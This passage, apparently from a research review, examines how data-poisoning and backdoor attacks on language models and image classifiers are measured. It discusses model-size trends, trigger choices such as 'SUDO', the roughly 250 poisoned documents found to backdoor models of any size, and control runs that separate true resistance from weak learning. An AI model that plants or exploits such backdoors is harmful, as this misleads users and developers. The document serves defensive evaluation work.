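If the logarithms are natural, a coefficient of 0.063 means a tenfold increase in size raises the learned score by about 0.15. The p-value is the chance of a trend at least this strong if size had no effect. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the trends for harmful answers and political bias are statistically significant, but the trend for code is not. The political bias and code scores have ranges twice as wide as the harmful answers score, so relative to its range, the trend for political bias is about a third as strong as the one for harmful answers.

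If larger models only learned faster, their lead should eventually shrink. For harmful answers, the coefficient was 0.037 after one pass, 0.062 after two and 0.063 after five, so the lead hardly changed after the second pass. Larger models may eventually learn more of the harmful behavior, however long the small ones train. The lead may also have lasted because the learning rate fell steadily to zero over the five passes, so all the models were learning very little by the end and the small ones had no chance to catch up.

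Gemma-2 went against the trend, as its larger versions took up less poison than its smaller ones. The lowest estimate among eight series will be low partly by chance, so Bowen and colleagues applied a correction that pulls extreme estimates towards the average. Gemma-2's corrected coefficients were still negative for harmful answers (−0.063) and political bias (−0.141), but close to zero for the code backdoor. Without Gemma-2, the trend in the other series was significant for all three kinds of poison after five passes.

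They suggest that distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another, may explain the exception. Alternatively, the larger Gemma-2 models may be normal and the smallest unusually vulnerable, since it took up more poison than other models of about its size. Training the models on harmless material in the same set-up could test whether uptake of poison only reflects the speed of learning. If it does, the larger Gemma-2 models should also learn the harmless material more slowly than the small one. If they learn it faster while taking up less poison, that would be good evidence of selective resistance.

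### Learning rate, low-rank training and the grader

All 24 models had the same starting learning rate, but a rate that suits one size may be too low or too high for another, and the rate has a large effect on poisoning. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German after a trigger, lowering the learning-rate multiplier from 16 to 1 raised the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. In the James Bond attack, Wan and colleagues made the learning rate ten times lower, which reduced the attack's success rate from 92.8% to 29.9% and ordinary accuracy by 8%. The smallest model, trained at the normal rate, had a higher attack success rate of 40%.

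Some of the size trend could therefore come from how well one learning rate suits each model, and a poor match could also hide a stronger trend. Halder and colleagues instead set the rate according to the number of parameters, but then size and learning rate change together. Either choice is acceptable, but researchers need to know how well each model learns harmless material at its learning rate.

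Bowen and colleagues also used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) throughout, with a rank of 16. They think full fine-tuning would probably give similar results, partly because LoRA roughly preserves the relative numbers of trainable parameters across models. This is only loosely true at a fixed rank, because larger models get more trainable parameters but a smaller share of their total. LoRA adds 32,000 parameters to a square layer 1,000 units wide, or 3.2% of the original million, and 256,000 to one 8,000 units wide, or 0.4% of the original 64 million. Liang and colleagues found that LoRA often made backdoors less effective, so using it may have hidden part of a size effect in the code test.

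The grader is probably the most serious of the three problems. It scores harmful answers on how specific and convincing they are, as well as on whether the model refused. Bowen and colleagues chose this grader because a model has to be both willing and able to help someone do harm. That is reasonable for measuring danger, but larger models usually write better answers.

Suppose a small model and a large one refuse every harmful request before training and answer every one afterwards. If the grader gives the small model's answers 0.6 and the large model's 0.9, the large model's learned score is 0.3 higher, even though the poison changed both models' willingness to answer by the same amount. Subtracting the score from before training doesn't correct this, because both models scored zero when they refused, regardless of their skill.

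The code score has the same problem. It multiplies (Vulnerable − 0.5) by (Quality − 3), where Vulnerable is 1 if the program has the security hole and 0 otherwise, and Quality runs from 1 to 5. A model that always inserts the hole scores 1 if its programs are otherwise excellent but only 0.5 if they are somewhat good. As printed, the formula also gives the top score of 1 to a safe program of the lowest quality, although the paper says useless answers score 0. Either the formula contains a misprint or the grader counted some bad programs as poisoned.

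Souly and colleagues point out that greater capability can bias harmfulness scores. They chose the German backdoor partly to avoid this, because a grader can check which language a model uses without judging how well it writes.

### Two explanations and a way to test them

Bowen and colleagues suggest that the size trend may arise because larger models are more sample-efficient or because their safety training is easier to remove. They propose testing whether the trend is stronger for harmful than for harmless behaviour.

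If the two trends are equally strong, faster learning is enough to explain the results. If the trend is stronger for harmful behaviour, size probably brings some additional weakness, such as safety training that comes off more easily. It could also be weaker for harmful behaviour, in which case larger models would be more selective even though they take up more poison. These invented figures show how that could happen:

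| Model | Uptake of poison | Uptake of harmless habit |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 20% | 25% |
| Large | 40% | 80% |

The large model resists poisoning better than the small one, relative to how much each learns. It learns the poison half as much as the harmless habit, compared with four-fifths as much for the small model. A benchmark that reports only attack success would rank the small model as more resistant.

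Weaker safety training can't be the whole explanation. The models that Wan and colleagues poisoned had been trained to follow instructions but had no separate safety training to lose, and neither did the classifiers in *Fragile Giants*. Poisoning still affected larger models more in the James Bond attack and in many of the subgroup attacks. Both causes may contribute in the newer language models, which had all received safety training.

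Researchers would need to choose the harmless habit carefully. A safety-trained model already knows how to answer questions, so harmful examples may only have to stop it from refusing. But it would have to learn a new habit, such as using an invented file format, from scratch. If model size affected the two differently, the reason might be that only one of them involves learning a new habit rather than reversing an old one.

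### A nearly constant number of poisoned documents

Souly and colleagues studied pretraining, where developers usually give larger models more data. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch, on about 20 tokens per parameter. The largest model was therefore trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents that taught the model to write gibberish after a trigger. They trained 72 models in all, using three random seeds for each combination.

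The attack's success was measured by how much the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's own output. A rise of 50 meant noticeably worse text. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 or 500 the rise was above 200 at the end of training for every model size. The backdoor also started working at a similar stage of training in all the models, most clearly with 500 documents.

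Two opposing effects could produce this result. A larger model may learn more from each poisoned document, but the extra clean text in its training data dilutes the poison. If the effects cancel out, the attacker needs about the same number of poisoned documents at every model size.

The same result would appear if neither effect were important, and some of the evidence supports this explanation. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and double the usual amount of text, and the attack worked about as well as it did with the usual amount. If four times as much clean text makes little difference, there is little dilution for sample efficiency to offset.

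These extra runs also come close to a direct test of size. The 600-million-parameter model with double the usual data was trained on about 24 billion tokens, and the 2-billion-parameter model with half the usual data was trained on about 20 billion. The larger model is more than three times the size of the smaller one, but both were trained on similar amounts of clean text and the same number of poisoned documents. If larger models learned this backdoor much faster, the attack should have worked noticeably better on the larger one.

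The amount of clean data also had little effect in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to answer harmful requests after a trigger, on datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 examples. According to a formula they fitted to the results, a dataset 100 times larger requires only three or four more poisoned examples for the same success rate. They caution that other formulas could fit the results about as well.

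Another experiment tested whether more clean training beforehand makes a model harder to poison. The researchers took three copies of Pythia, a 6.9-billion-parameter model, saved after 35,000, 71,000 and 142,000 batches of clean text. The learning rate is normally lower later in pretraining, which could make the later copies seem resistant, so the researchers used the same low rate for all three. They then trained each copy on ten batches of entirely poisoned text that taught it to switch to German. The attack worked well on every copy after four batches, so four times as much clean training gave no obvious protection. Because all three copies were the same size, the experiment can't show whether a larger model would have needed fewer batches.

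Earlier clean training did matter in one fine-tuning test that used much less poison. Twenty poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor at the start of fine-tuning, but not at the end, after the model had trained on harmless instructions. Souly and colleagues have no good explanation for this. The result suggests that the effect of clean data may be easier to see when there is barely enough poison to plant a backdoor, and ten full batches are far more than that.

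The main experiment would also have missed moderate differences between model sizes. If the smallest model needed 240 poisoned documents and the largest needed 110, the attack would fail on both with 100 and succeed on both with 250. The measurements during training make a difference of that size unlikely, but they vary too much between runs to exclude a smaller one. Size might also matter more for a backdoor that requires more skill than writing gibberish.

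Souly and colleagues say that size may increase the effect of poison, provided that extra clean data weakens that effect at least slightly. Their results and those of Bowen and colleagues can both be right if the effect of size is small. The two experiments also studied different kinds of learning. One trained models from scratch, and the other fine-tuned finished models, the larger of which usually have more knowledge and skill from earlier training.

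### What size can explain

Larger models often take up more poison than smaller ones when both get the same dose and neither has finished learning, especially in fine-tuning. Clear exceptions include Gemma-2 and the second attack by Wan and colleagues. Sun and colleagues found no consistent effect of size in PoisonForge, and Halder and colleagues found that the effect depended on the poison rate.

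Faster learning could explain most of the cases where larger models did worse, but so could a special weakness to harmful data. The experiments cannot separate the two because they did not include training models of different sizes on a harmless behaviour as rare as the poison. Without that comparison, even a perfectly consistent size trend would not show which explanation is right.

An attacker may not care which explanation is right. If 250 documents are enough to poison a model of any size, models trained on more of the web are easier to attack in practice, because the attacker has more places to put the same number of documents. That would be true even if larger models were no more susceptible to each document.

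The explanation matters to a developer choosing a model size. If small models are less affected by poisoning only because they learn more slowly, training a larger model for less time may protect it just as well. In the James Bond attack, after two passes through the training data, the 3-billion-parameter model gave the planted answer about half as often as the 770-million-parameter model did after ten. To choose between them, a developer would also need to know which had learned more from the rare, legitimate examples in its data.

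## How current benchmarks score poisoning, and what their scores leave out

Most published poisoning benchmarks are designed to compare attacks, so they report how often each way of planting poison succeeds. A developer choosing between models might use the same numbers to rank the models by their resistance to poisoning, but this is only safe if a model can't get a good score by learning little.

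The benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues uses image classifiers. Sun and colleagues built PoisonForge for language models that learn from instructions and answers. *PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) poisons preference data, which are pairs of answers with one marked as better. *BackdoorLLM* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) compares several kinds of backdoor in chat models. The last column below shows the result for a no-learning baseline, which for a language model is the original model without the extra training.

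| Benchmark | Main score | No-learning baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarzschild and colleagues | Share of trials in which the network gives a chosen picture the attacker's label | About 10% with ten classes |
| Sun and colleagues | Share of poems or stories that contain the planted term | However often the original model uses the term anyway |
| Fu and colleagues | Rate of the planted term with the trigger, minus its rate in a model trained on clean data | Close to zero |
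| Li and colleagues | Share of prompts with the trigger that produce the planted behaviour | 0.1% to 83%, depending on the model and behaviour |

The 10% in the top row comes from chance, since an untrained network picks the attacker's label about one time in ten. An unpoisoned network that is right 90% of the time and spreads its errors evenly over the nine wrong labels makes that mistake only about 1% of the time. So on this benchmark, a network that has learned nothing looks worse than an accurate unpoisoned one.

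The language-model benchmarks offer less protection. Li and colleagues report results for the original models next to those for the poisoned ones. Across four models and four planted behaviours, the original had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) in all 16 comparisons, so a ranking by ASR alone would always put it first.

### Poison percentages and network architectures

Schwarzschild and colleagues base their warning about poison percentages on tests of four attacks, in which they changed the size of the training set but always poisoned 1% of the pictures:

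| Attack | 5 of 500 | 50 of 5,000 | 500 of 50,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convex polytope | 100% | 88% | 26% |
| Feature collision | 46% | 63% | 78% |
| Hidden-trigger backdoor | 26% | 50% | 53% |
| Clean-label backdoor | 6% | 10% | 92% |

Convex polytope is the strongest attack on the smallest dataset and the weakest on the largest, while the reverse is true of the clean-label backdoor. Each attack ran in roughly the set-up its inventors had used, which explains part of the difference between their results. When the researchers gave all four attacks the same set-up, the clean-label backdoor's success rate never rose above 5%, and convex polytope's peaked at 33% with 25 poisoned pictures before falling to 4% with 500.

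The clean-label backdoor may have scored only 6% with 500 pictures because the network had learned little. It was the only one of the four attacks in which the network trained from scratch, and 500 pictures are too few to teach it much. Even with 2,500, three standard networks were right only 60% to 69% of the time. The 6% is therefore poor evidence that small datasets protect a network that has learned its task.

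The benchmark also compares network designs. An attack called Witches' Brew slightly alters training pictures so that training on them moves the network's weights in the same direction as training on a mislabelled copy of the target would. With 500 altered pictures among 50,000, it succeeded 45% of the time on ResNet-18, 25% on MobileNetV2 and 8% on VGG11. With 100 trials per network, chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large.

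VGG11 could be more resistant, or it could be worse at learning from a few unusual pictures. But the attacker also designed the poison on a copy of ResNet-18 and had no copy of the other two networks, which can make a large difference. In another test, an attack called bullseye polytope succeeded 85% of the time on the network the attacker had and an average of 8.5% of the time on two others.

The published accuracies do not settle the question. ResNet-18 and MobileNetV2 reach 95% and 93% on clean pictures, so they learn the ordinary task about equally well, yet the attack worked almost twice as often on ResNet-18. With only 2,500 training pictures, MobileNetV2 was more accurate, at 69% compared with 60%. This suggests that the attacker's copy is a more likely reason for ResNet-18's worse result than an ability to learn more from limited data. The paper lists no accuracy for VGG11 on the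 full dataset. On a harder set with 100 classes, VGG11 was the least accurate, at 68% compared with 72% and 74% for the other two, so weak learning remains a possible explanation for its result.

In another of their results, a network became both more accurate and harder to poison. When they rescaled the pictures and trained on randomly cropped and flipped copies, the accuracy of AlexNet, a small older network, rose from 74% to 82%, while feature collision's success rate fell from 92% to 42%. Weaker learning of the task can't explain the attack's lower success rate. However, the network's accuracy on its own training pictures fell from nearly 100% to 90%, so it fitted individual pictures less closely. It may have learned less from each unusual picture, clean or poisoned, while learning more about the classes as a whole.

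Researchers submit sets of poisoned images, not models or defences, to the public leaderboard of Schwarzschild and colleagues. The leaderboard uses three network designs so that an attack can't do well by suiting only one of them.

### Ten poisoned examples in a thousand

Sun and colleagues fine-tuned 12 language models with between 2 and 32 billion parameters. They used 16 kinds of poison, made by combining four subjects (years, birds, places and people), a fixed term or any term from a category, and one or five mentions per example. These are the results for five of the models on the task of writing a poem from a title:

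| Model | Mean ASR | Highest ASR | Spillover | Change on standard tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 25.9% | 57.1% | 1.33% | 2.0 points |
| Gemma-2-9B | 35.8% | 70.8% | 0.25% | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.8% | 86.3% | 1.38% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-3-8B | 46.5% | 91.5% | 0.16% | 0.8 |
| Qwen-2-14B | 52.2% | 90.5% | 0.35% | 1.5 |

Mistral-7B had the lowest mean ASR of the 12 and Qwen-2-14B the highest. Spillover is the share of answers on other tasks that contain the planted term. The last column is the average change in accuracy, up or down, on MMLU (exam questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible ending) and ARC-Challenge (school science). The researchers found no spillover in the original models, whose change in accuracy is zero by definition.

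The paper calls its full table a leaderboard but marks a higher ASR as better, because it scores results from the attacker's perspective. It mainly concludes that poison design matters more than model size. Raising the number of mentions in each example from one to five increased the average ASR for a fixed term from 26.0% to 57.7%. Both versions use ten poisoned examples, so even a count of examples can hide a large difference in dose.

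The gap between the scores of Mistral-7B and Qwen-2-14B is probably real, since repeating the experiment on three other models with different samples of data changed their averages by only a few points. The order of models with similar scores is less certain. Several things besides resistance could have produced the gap, so it doesn't show that Mistral-7B resists poison twice as well as Qwen-2-14B.

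All the models were trained at the same learning rate, 0.0001, which may suit some better than others. Mistral-7B's scores on the standard tests changed more than any other model's, so training clearly affected it. But the paper does not report how well any model learned the harmless tasks, so we don't know whether Mistral-7B learned them as well as Qwen-2-14B did.

Some kinds of poison also test how well a model can work out a rule from a few examples. In one attack, the ten poisoned examples contained only seven different years. After training, the models used an average of 39 different years, 82% of which had not appeared in the poison. They had learned to mention years in general, and the attack's average ASR was 77.9%. When the poison used pop singers instead, the models mostly repeated two or three names from it, and the ASR was 12.7%. A model that was bad at forming rules would probably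 score well on the year test, but it would also be bad at learning harmless rules from ten examples.

The scores may also count terms that the model would have used without poisoning. Sun and colleagues checked the original models for planted terms on the other tasks, but they do not report doing so for poems and stories. One of the fixed terms is "birds", which must appear in a fair number of unpoisoned poems. The researchers found that terms more common on the web tended to have a higher ASR, and suggest that poisoning brings out familiar terms more easily. But a model would also use familiar terms more often without any poison. To separate the two explanations, they would need to know how often each original model writes "birds" in a poem.

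### Abilities kept and abilities gained

The standard tests in PoisonForge and the stability tests for protected language models both measure abilities a model already had. A model could score the same on MMLU whether it learned all 20 harmless tasks in the data or none of them.

This matters most when a change in training lowers the ASR. Sun and colleagues compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on three models and found a mean ASR of 43.1% with LoRA and 4.7% with full fine-tuning. Scores on the standard tests hardly changed with either method. They suggest that LoRA concentrates the poison's effect in a few directions, while full fine-tuning spreads it across all the parameters.

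However, full fine-tuning also used a learning rate ten times lower. Developers often choose a lower rate for it because it changes every parameter, but the fully fine-tuned models may simply have learned less. Their standard test scores moved by an average of 0.4 points, compared with 0.8 with LoRA. That would fit a smaller overall change, although differences this small could easily be noise. Liang and colleagues found instead that LoRA was usually more resistant to backdoors in BERT-large, so which method is more resistant seems to depend on the set-up.

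Another comparison concerns which words the model learns to predict. In the main experiments, training counted only errors in the answer. When the researchers also counted errors in the instruction, the mean ASR fell:

| Model | Answer only | Instruction and answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 45.3% | 22.5% |
| Qwen-2-7B | 37.1% | 4.4% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 33.5% | 26.3% |

Sun and colleagues call this a simple way to reduce the risk, because instructions contain no poison and take up part of each training step. But that leaves less of the step for harmless answers too. If training averages the error over all words and half of them belong to instructions, each word of an answer counts half as much as before, whether the answer is poisoned or not. The lower ASR could therefore come from the model learning less from every answer.

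The change also reversed the order of the models. Gemma-2-9B had the lowest ASR of the three when training counted only answers and the highest when training also counted instructions, so a developer who chose it for its resistance in the first setting would have had the least resistant model in the second.

The data for a better test already exist. The training set contains 50 examples from each of the 20 harmless tasks, so the researchers could grade each model on unused examples from the same tasks, before and after training. They also collected answers on 50 other harmless tasks, but only to count how often the planted term appeared. Grading those answers would show whether the model's skill had spread to new tasks. Neither test would measure how well a model learns something as rare as the planted habit, which is taught by only ten examples, compared with a thousand for the harmless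 tasks.

### Subtracting a reference model

Fu and colleagues account for terms that a model would mention even without poisoning. They train every model twice with the same settings, once on clean preferences and once on poisoned ones. In one attack, 3% of the preferred answers mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration, and the questions they answer end with the trigger "What do you think?". The attack score is how often the poisoned model mentions the subject after the trigger, minus how often the clean-trained model mentions it.

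Subtracting the rate after clean training is better than subtracting the rate before training, because clean training can change how often a model mentions Tesla. However, a model that learns nothing from the clean or the poisoned dataset still scores zero.

Averaged over the four subjects, the attack score was 0.7 points for Yi-1.5-9B and 81.9 for Qwen-1.5-14B. A second attack swaps the better and worse answers in 5% of the pairs so that the model gives worse answers after the trigger, and a separate grading model measures the drop in quality. The average drop was 26.9 for Yi-1.5-9B and 28.7 for Qwen-1.5-14B, so Yi-1.5-9B could learn from poisoned preferences. Its low score on the first attack therefore needs a narrower explanation. It may have been slow to learn to insert an unrelated name, and teaching it to insert a harmless name would test that.

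In the second attack, subtracting the clean-trained model's score has the useful side effect of penalizing weak learning, provided that the reference model did learn. Suppose clean training raises the quality of answers from 60 to 63, and a learner that ignores its data stays at 60. Compared with an ordinary clean-trained model, that learner appears to have lost three points.

Results also depend heavily on the trigger. These are the attack scores for inserting "Tesla" into answers:

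| Trigger | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-1.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| "What do you think?" | 5.6 | 64.8 |
| "SUDO" | 96.6 | 99.4 |
| "please" | 6.7 | 3.4 |
| A row of dots | 20.6 | 1.9 |

With the standard trigger, Llama-3-8B seems far more resistant than Qwen-1.5-14B. With "SUDO", both models learn the backdoor almost perfectly, and with the row of dots Llama-3-8B does worse. Fu and colleagues find that triggers tend to work better when they don't fit the surrounding text. A model can presumably pick out such triggers more easily, so Llama-3-8B's low score with the standard trigger may mean only that it had trouble telling when to mention Tesla.

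The benchmark's overall score multiplies attack success by stealth, which measures how closely the poisoned model matches the clean one when the trigger is absent. This makes sense for an attacker, who wants the backdoor to stay hidden, but it can be badly wrong as a measure of resistance. If a poisoned model mentions Tesla in 80% of its answers with or without the trigger, and the clean model never does, attack success is 80% and stealth is 20%, for an overall score of 16%. A model that mentions Tesla 20% of the time with the trigger and never without it scores 20% overall. The first model would rank as more resistant, even though it mentions Tesla more often both with and without the trigger.

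A similar doubt applies to training methods. IPO had the lowest average attack score of five methods for learning from preferences, 22.7 compared with 30.0 for the standard method. Fu and colleagues think this is partly because IPO fits the training pairs less closely. If so, it may also learn less from honest pairs.

Li and colleagues report the ASR of each original model, so readers can do the subtraction themselves. The figures below are for backdoors that make a model answer harmful requests, averaged over five attacks:

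| Model | Original, with trigger | Poisoned, with trigger | Poisoned, without trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 83.2% | 88.9% | 57.6% |
| Llama-2-13B | 15.8% | 89.8% | 10.3% |

The two poisoned models are almost equally vulnerable by ASR, but Llama-2-13B looks much worse by uptake, because its ASR rose 74 points while Mistral-7B's rose about six. Mistral-7B's ASR could have risen by at most 17 points, since the model already answered most harmful requests before training. Without the trigger, it answered fewer harmful requests after training than the 84.5% it had answered before. It had therefore learned to behave differently depending on the trigger, and its uptake leaves out most of the 31-point gap between its answer rates with and without the trigger.

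Li and colleagues also tested attacks that put false reasoning steps into a prompt instead of poisoning the training data. Models that reason well were more vulnerable to these attacks, and the paper describes less capable models as "too naive" to attack effectively. Ranking models by their resistance to such attacks could put the weakest reasoners first.

### Scores that include accuracy

Many studies of backdoor defences for image classifiers try to prevent a useless model from winning by including clean accuracy in the score. One such score, the defence effectiveness rating, compares a defended model with an undefended one:

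rating = (fall in ASR − fall in clean accuracy + 1) ÷ 2

The falls in attack success rate and accuracy are both written as fractions, and a rise in either counts as zero. A defence scores 0.5 if it changes neither, and 1 if it cuts the attack success rate from 100% to zero without lowering accuracy.

Robust accuracy, another common measure, is the share of pictures containing the trigger that the model still labels correctly. It is stricter than ASR because a model gets no credit for giving such a picture a wrong label other than the attacker's target.

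Both measures expose a model that has learned nothing, but they can still favour one that fails to learn rare things. Suppose a test set has 10,000 pictures in ten classes, and 100 of them show rare kinds that are as uncommon in the training data as the poison. An undefended model gets 95% of all the pictures right, including 95 of the rare ones. A slow learner gets only five of the rare ones right but does as well on the rest. A selective defence keeps all the accuracy and lets through slightly more of the poison. If a model that ignores the trigger labels a picture as accurately as it would without one, the scores are:

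| Model | ASR | Clean accuracy | Accuracy on rare kinds | Rating | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 98% | 95.0% | 95% | 0.50 | 2% |
| Random guessing | 10% | 10.0% | 10% | 0.52 | 10% |
| Slow learner | 8% | 94.1% | 5% | 0.95 | 87% |
| Selective defence | 18% | 95.0% | 95% | 0.90 | 78% |

Random guessing does badly on both measures, as it should. But the slow learner beats the selective defence on both, because losing 90 rare pictures lowers its accuracy by less than one percentage point. Giving accuracy more weight would not easily fix this. In this example, a point of accuracy would have to count for more than 11 points of ASR for the selective defence to score higher, and the necessary weight would change with the number of rare pictures in the test set.

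Oprea and Jagielski's friendly fire, or accuracy itself, could catch the slow learner, but only if the researcher measured it on the rare kinds.

### Datasets that are harder to poison

The choice of dataset can affect a score as much as the choice of model. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, attacked simple linear classifiers on several standard datasets, with no defence in place. They added poison equal to 3% of the clean data and used the best of several attacks meant to lower overall accuracy. These are some of the results for one type of classifier, the support vector machine:

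| Dataset | Error before poisoning | Increase in error | Separation ÷ spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten 6s and 9s | 0.3% | 2.7 points | 6.92 |
| Adult (incomes) | 21.5% | 3.2 | 9.65 |
| Dogfish (dogs and fish) | 0.8% | 7.9 | 5.14 |
| Enron (spam email) | 2.9% | 31.9 | 1.18 |

The same kind of learner looks resistant to poisoning on handwritten digits and extremely vulnerable on spam. When two classes have large separation and small spread, an attacker has to move the boundary a long way before many examples fall on the wrong side. Separation is the distance between the class averages, measured in the direction the classifier uses to tell the classes apart, and spread is how much the examples within each class vary in that direction.

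The other factor is how extreme the poisoned examples can be. Suya and colleagues prove a limit for linear classifiers:

error after poisoning ≤ loss of the clean model on clean data + *ε* × largest loss from one poisoned example

Here *ε* is the amount of poison relative to the clean data, and the largest loss depends on the range of examples the attacker may add. Training picks the boundary with the lowest total loss, so the chosen boundary can't have a higher total loss than the clean model's boundary would. If the clean model fits well and each poisoned example can add only a little loss, the total stays small, and so does the error. On the Enron data, the classes are close together compared with the range of possible emails, so neither part of the limit gives much protection.

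The researchers stress that they show only a correlation for real datasets. Still, the correlation means that we learn little about the models by comparing ASRs from different datasets, and a benchmark with a single dataset may mostly measure how easy that dataset is to poison.

Scoring poisoning by the increase in error can also make a dataset seem safer than it is. On the handwritten digits, an increase of 2.7 points multiplies the error rate by ten, while on the Adult data an increase of 3.2 points multiplies it by only 1.15. Suya and colleagues acknowledge that how many times the error rate multiplies may matter more where security is critical.

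One of their experiments is good evidence that resistance need not come from weak learning. They trained linear classifiers to tell trucks from ships, using features extracted by neural networks. As the networks got deeper or trained for longer, the features separated the two classes better and poison did less damage, with a correlation of −0.98 between separation and the increase in error. Improving the features would therefore make a classifier both better and harder to poison, at least for attacks on overall accuracy. The result may not carry over to backdoor attacks, which don't need to move the boundary between ordinary trucks and ships.

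### Checks in newer work

Some experiments from 2026 include checks that the main benchmarks lack. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) describes a test in which 10% of preference pairs teach models to be negative about AI. Besides counting negative answers, the researchers compared how likely the models were to produce the attacker's preferred answer and the rejected one. The models had learned the poisoned preference, but it carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts, so the ASR alone would have made them look more resistant than they were.

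The same experiment measured how much the models improved on a benchmark for the harmless purpose of the training, and they still improved when the poison was included. This comes closer to measuring new learning than comparing MMLU scores does. But it is an overall gain, so it might hide a failure to learn anything rare.

Some recent work does not address the problem. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) compares two attacks and leaves to future work whether models with greater capacity are more susceptible. It also leaves open how much a defence would reduce performance on clean tasks.

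*Phantom Transfer* (2026) is more careful about reference points. It studies poison that makes models mention a chosen subject, and shows how often they mention related subjects after clean training alongside the results after poisoned training. It also compares defences that filter or rewrite the data with removing 10% of the examples at random. If a filter removes a similar amount and lowers the ASR no further than random removal does, the test gives no evidence that the filter can find poison.

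## Which control runs separate resistance from weak learning

To tell resistance from weak learning, researchers can repeat a poisoning experiment with one thing changed. Four such runs are especially useful:

| Run | What changes | What it can rule out | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| No-learning baseline | The model gets no training | A test that a model can pass without learning | Models that learn a little |
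| Clean control | The data contain no poison | Effects of the trigger or the defence that have nothing to do with poison | Failure to learn rare things |
| Harmless counterpart | A harmless behaviour replaces the planted one | A general failure to learn from a few unusual examples | Differences in how hard the two behaviours are to learn |
| Slowed baseline | An undefended model trains less | A defence that only slows learning | Kinds of weak learning that the researchers did not imitate |

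In the earlier example of the firm whose model answers customers' letters, the attacker could now use a trigger. Ten training letters would contain the phrase "as I said in June", and the replies to them would recommend an investment fund. If the firm tries a defence and the attack success rate falls from 41% to 23%, it will want to know whether the defence resists the poison or just makes the model learn less.

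### A model with no training

The no-learning baseline takes the least work of the four, because the firm only has to give the test letters to the model from before the poisoned training. If that model never recommends the fund, it scores 0%, which is better than the defended model's 23%, so a model can pass this test without learning anything.

The starting rate can depend on details of the prompt. In one experiment in *Homeopathic Learning*, the planted trait is a preference for owls. The original model already names the owl as its favourite animal more often for some users' names than for others. The researchers therefore measure how much the rate rises for the trigger name and subtract the average rise for other names.

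Comparison with an untrained model can't identify a model that learns a little of everything, because such a model does better than the untrained one on harmless tasks even though it may be no more selective in what it learns.

### The same training without the poison

A clean control takes three steps:

1. Start with the same model, defence and settings.
2. Put an ordinary example in place of each poisoned one, so that the amount of data and the number of training steps stay the same.
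3. Test the finished model on ordinary inputs and on inputs that contain the trigger.

The replacement examples should differ from the poison only in what makes it poisonous. *Phantom Transfer* does this well. To make the poison, the researchers tell a "teacher" model to love, say, the United Kingdom and to answer ordinary questions concisely. They remove any answers that allude to the UK and train a "student" model on the rest. The student then tends to name the UK as its favourite country. For the control, they drop the instruction about the UK but keep the questions and the request to be concise. Students trained on the control answers almost never name the UK, so training on short answers can't be causing the preference.

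*When the World Lies* (Riaño, Abad and colleagues, 2026) uses clean controls to test a repair. The paper studies world models, which are learned simulators that predict what an action will do. A developer can download a world model and use it to train a robot controller. In the paper, an attacker poisons the world model before releasing it. The developer then trains the controller on clean data, but when a small red patch appears in the camera image, the controller makes a movement the attacker chose.

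In one task, a simulated figure has to walk, and its return is the total reward it collects in one attempt. With a poisoned world model, the return was 961 without the patch and 42 with it. With a clean world model, it was 940 either way.

The researchers tried to repair the poisoned model by training it further on clean data. They gave a clean model the same repair, then trained a new controller on each. The table gives the return without the patch, then with it:

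| Clean data for repair | Learning rate | Poisoned model | Clean control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.0001 | 952 → 17 | 957 → 955 |
| Full | 0.001 | 811 → 65 | 863 → 846 |
| Full | 0.003 | 648 → 670 | 156 → 121 |
| Limited | 0.0001 | 964 → 49 | 957 → 954 |
| Limited | 0.001 | 959 → 120 | 890 → 865 |
| Limited | 0.003 | 52 → 59 | 51 → 43 |

At the lowest learning rate, the backdoor survived the repair. In the control run, a clean model given the same repair still had a return of 955 with the patch in view, which rules out the possibility that the repair had made the model so fragile that any odd image would confuse the controller.

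With the full data and the highest rate, the gap disappears, but the same repair reduced the clean model's return to 156 without the patch and 121 with it. The repair can evidently do far more damage than one would infer from the poisoned model's figures. Without the clean model for comparison, one would probably conclude that a strong repair removes the backdoor and lowers performance by about a third, which some developers might accept. Riaño and colleagues conclude that aggressive repair removes the backdoor only by substantially degrading control.

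But the control doesn't prove that general damage closed the gap. The repaired poisoned model still walked fairly well with and without the patch, so it seems to have lost the backdoor and kept much of its skill. Oddly, the repair damaged it much less than it damaged the clean model. The published figures have no ranges, and at this learning rate results may vary a lot between runs.

The result with limited data is easier to interpret. The gap also vanishes there, but only because neither controller can walk any more, so the repair would look completely successful on a benchmark that reported only the gap.

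In another task, a simulated arm has to reach a target, and the patch does some harm even without poisoning. It reduced the success rate from 81% to 52% with a clean world model and from 78% to 11% with a poisoned one, so the backdoor probably isn't responsible for all of the drop with the poisoned model. The direction of the arm's movements is better evidence of a backdoor. On a scale where 1 means identical to the attacker's chosen direction and 0 means unrelated to it, the average was 0.95 with the poisoned model and about 0 with the clean one.

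A clean control still can't tell the firm whether its defended model would learn a harmless habit from ten letters.

### Teaching something harmless in the same way

To find out, the firm has to teach the model a harmless behaviour at the same dose as the poison. Bowen and colleagues proposed a comparison of this kind for models of different sizes. Trainability tests for protected models are similar, but they usually teach a whole task with many examples. For a backdoor, a harmless counterpart needs to be as rare as the poison. The firm could build one as follows:

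1. Choose a second trigger of the same type. If the poison uses "as I said in June", the counterpart might use "as we agreed in March". Both phrases should be equally rare in the other letters and fit equally well into the text.
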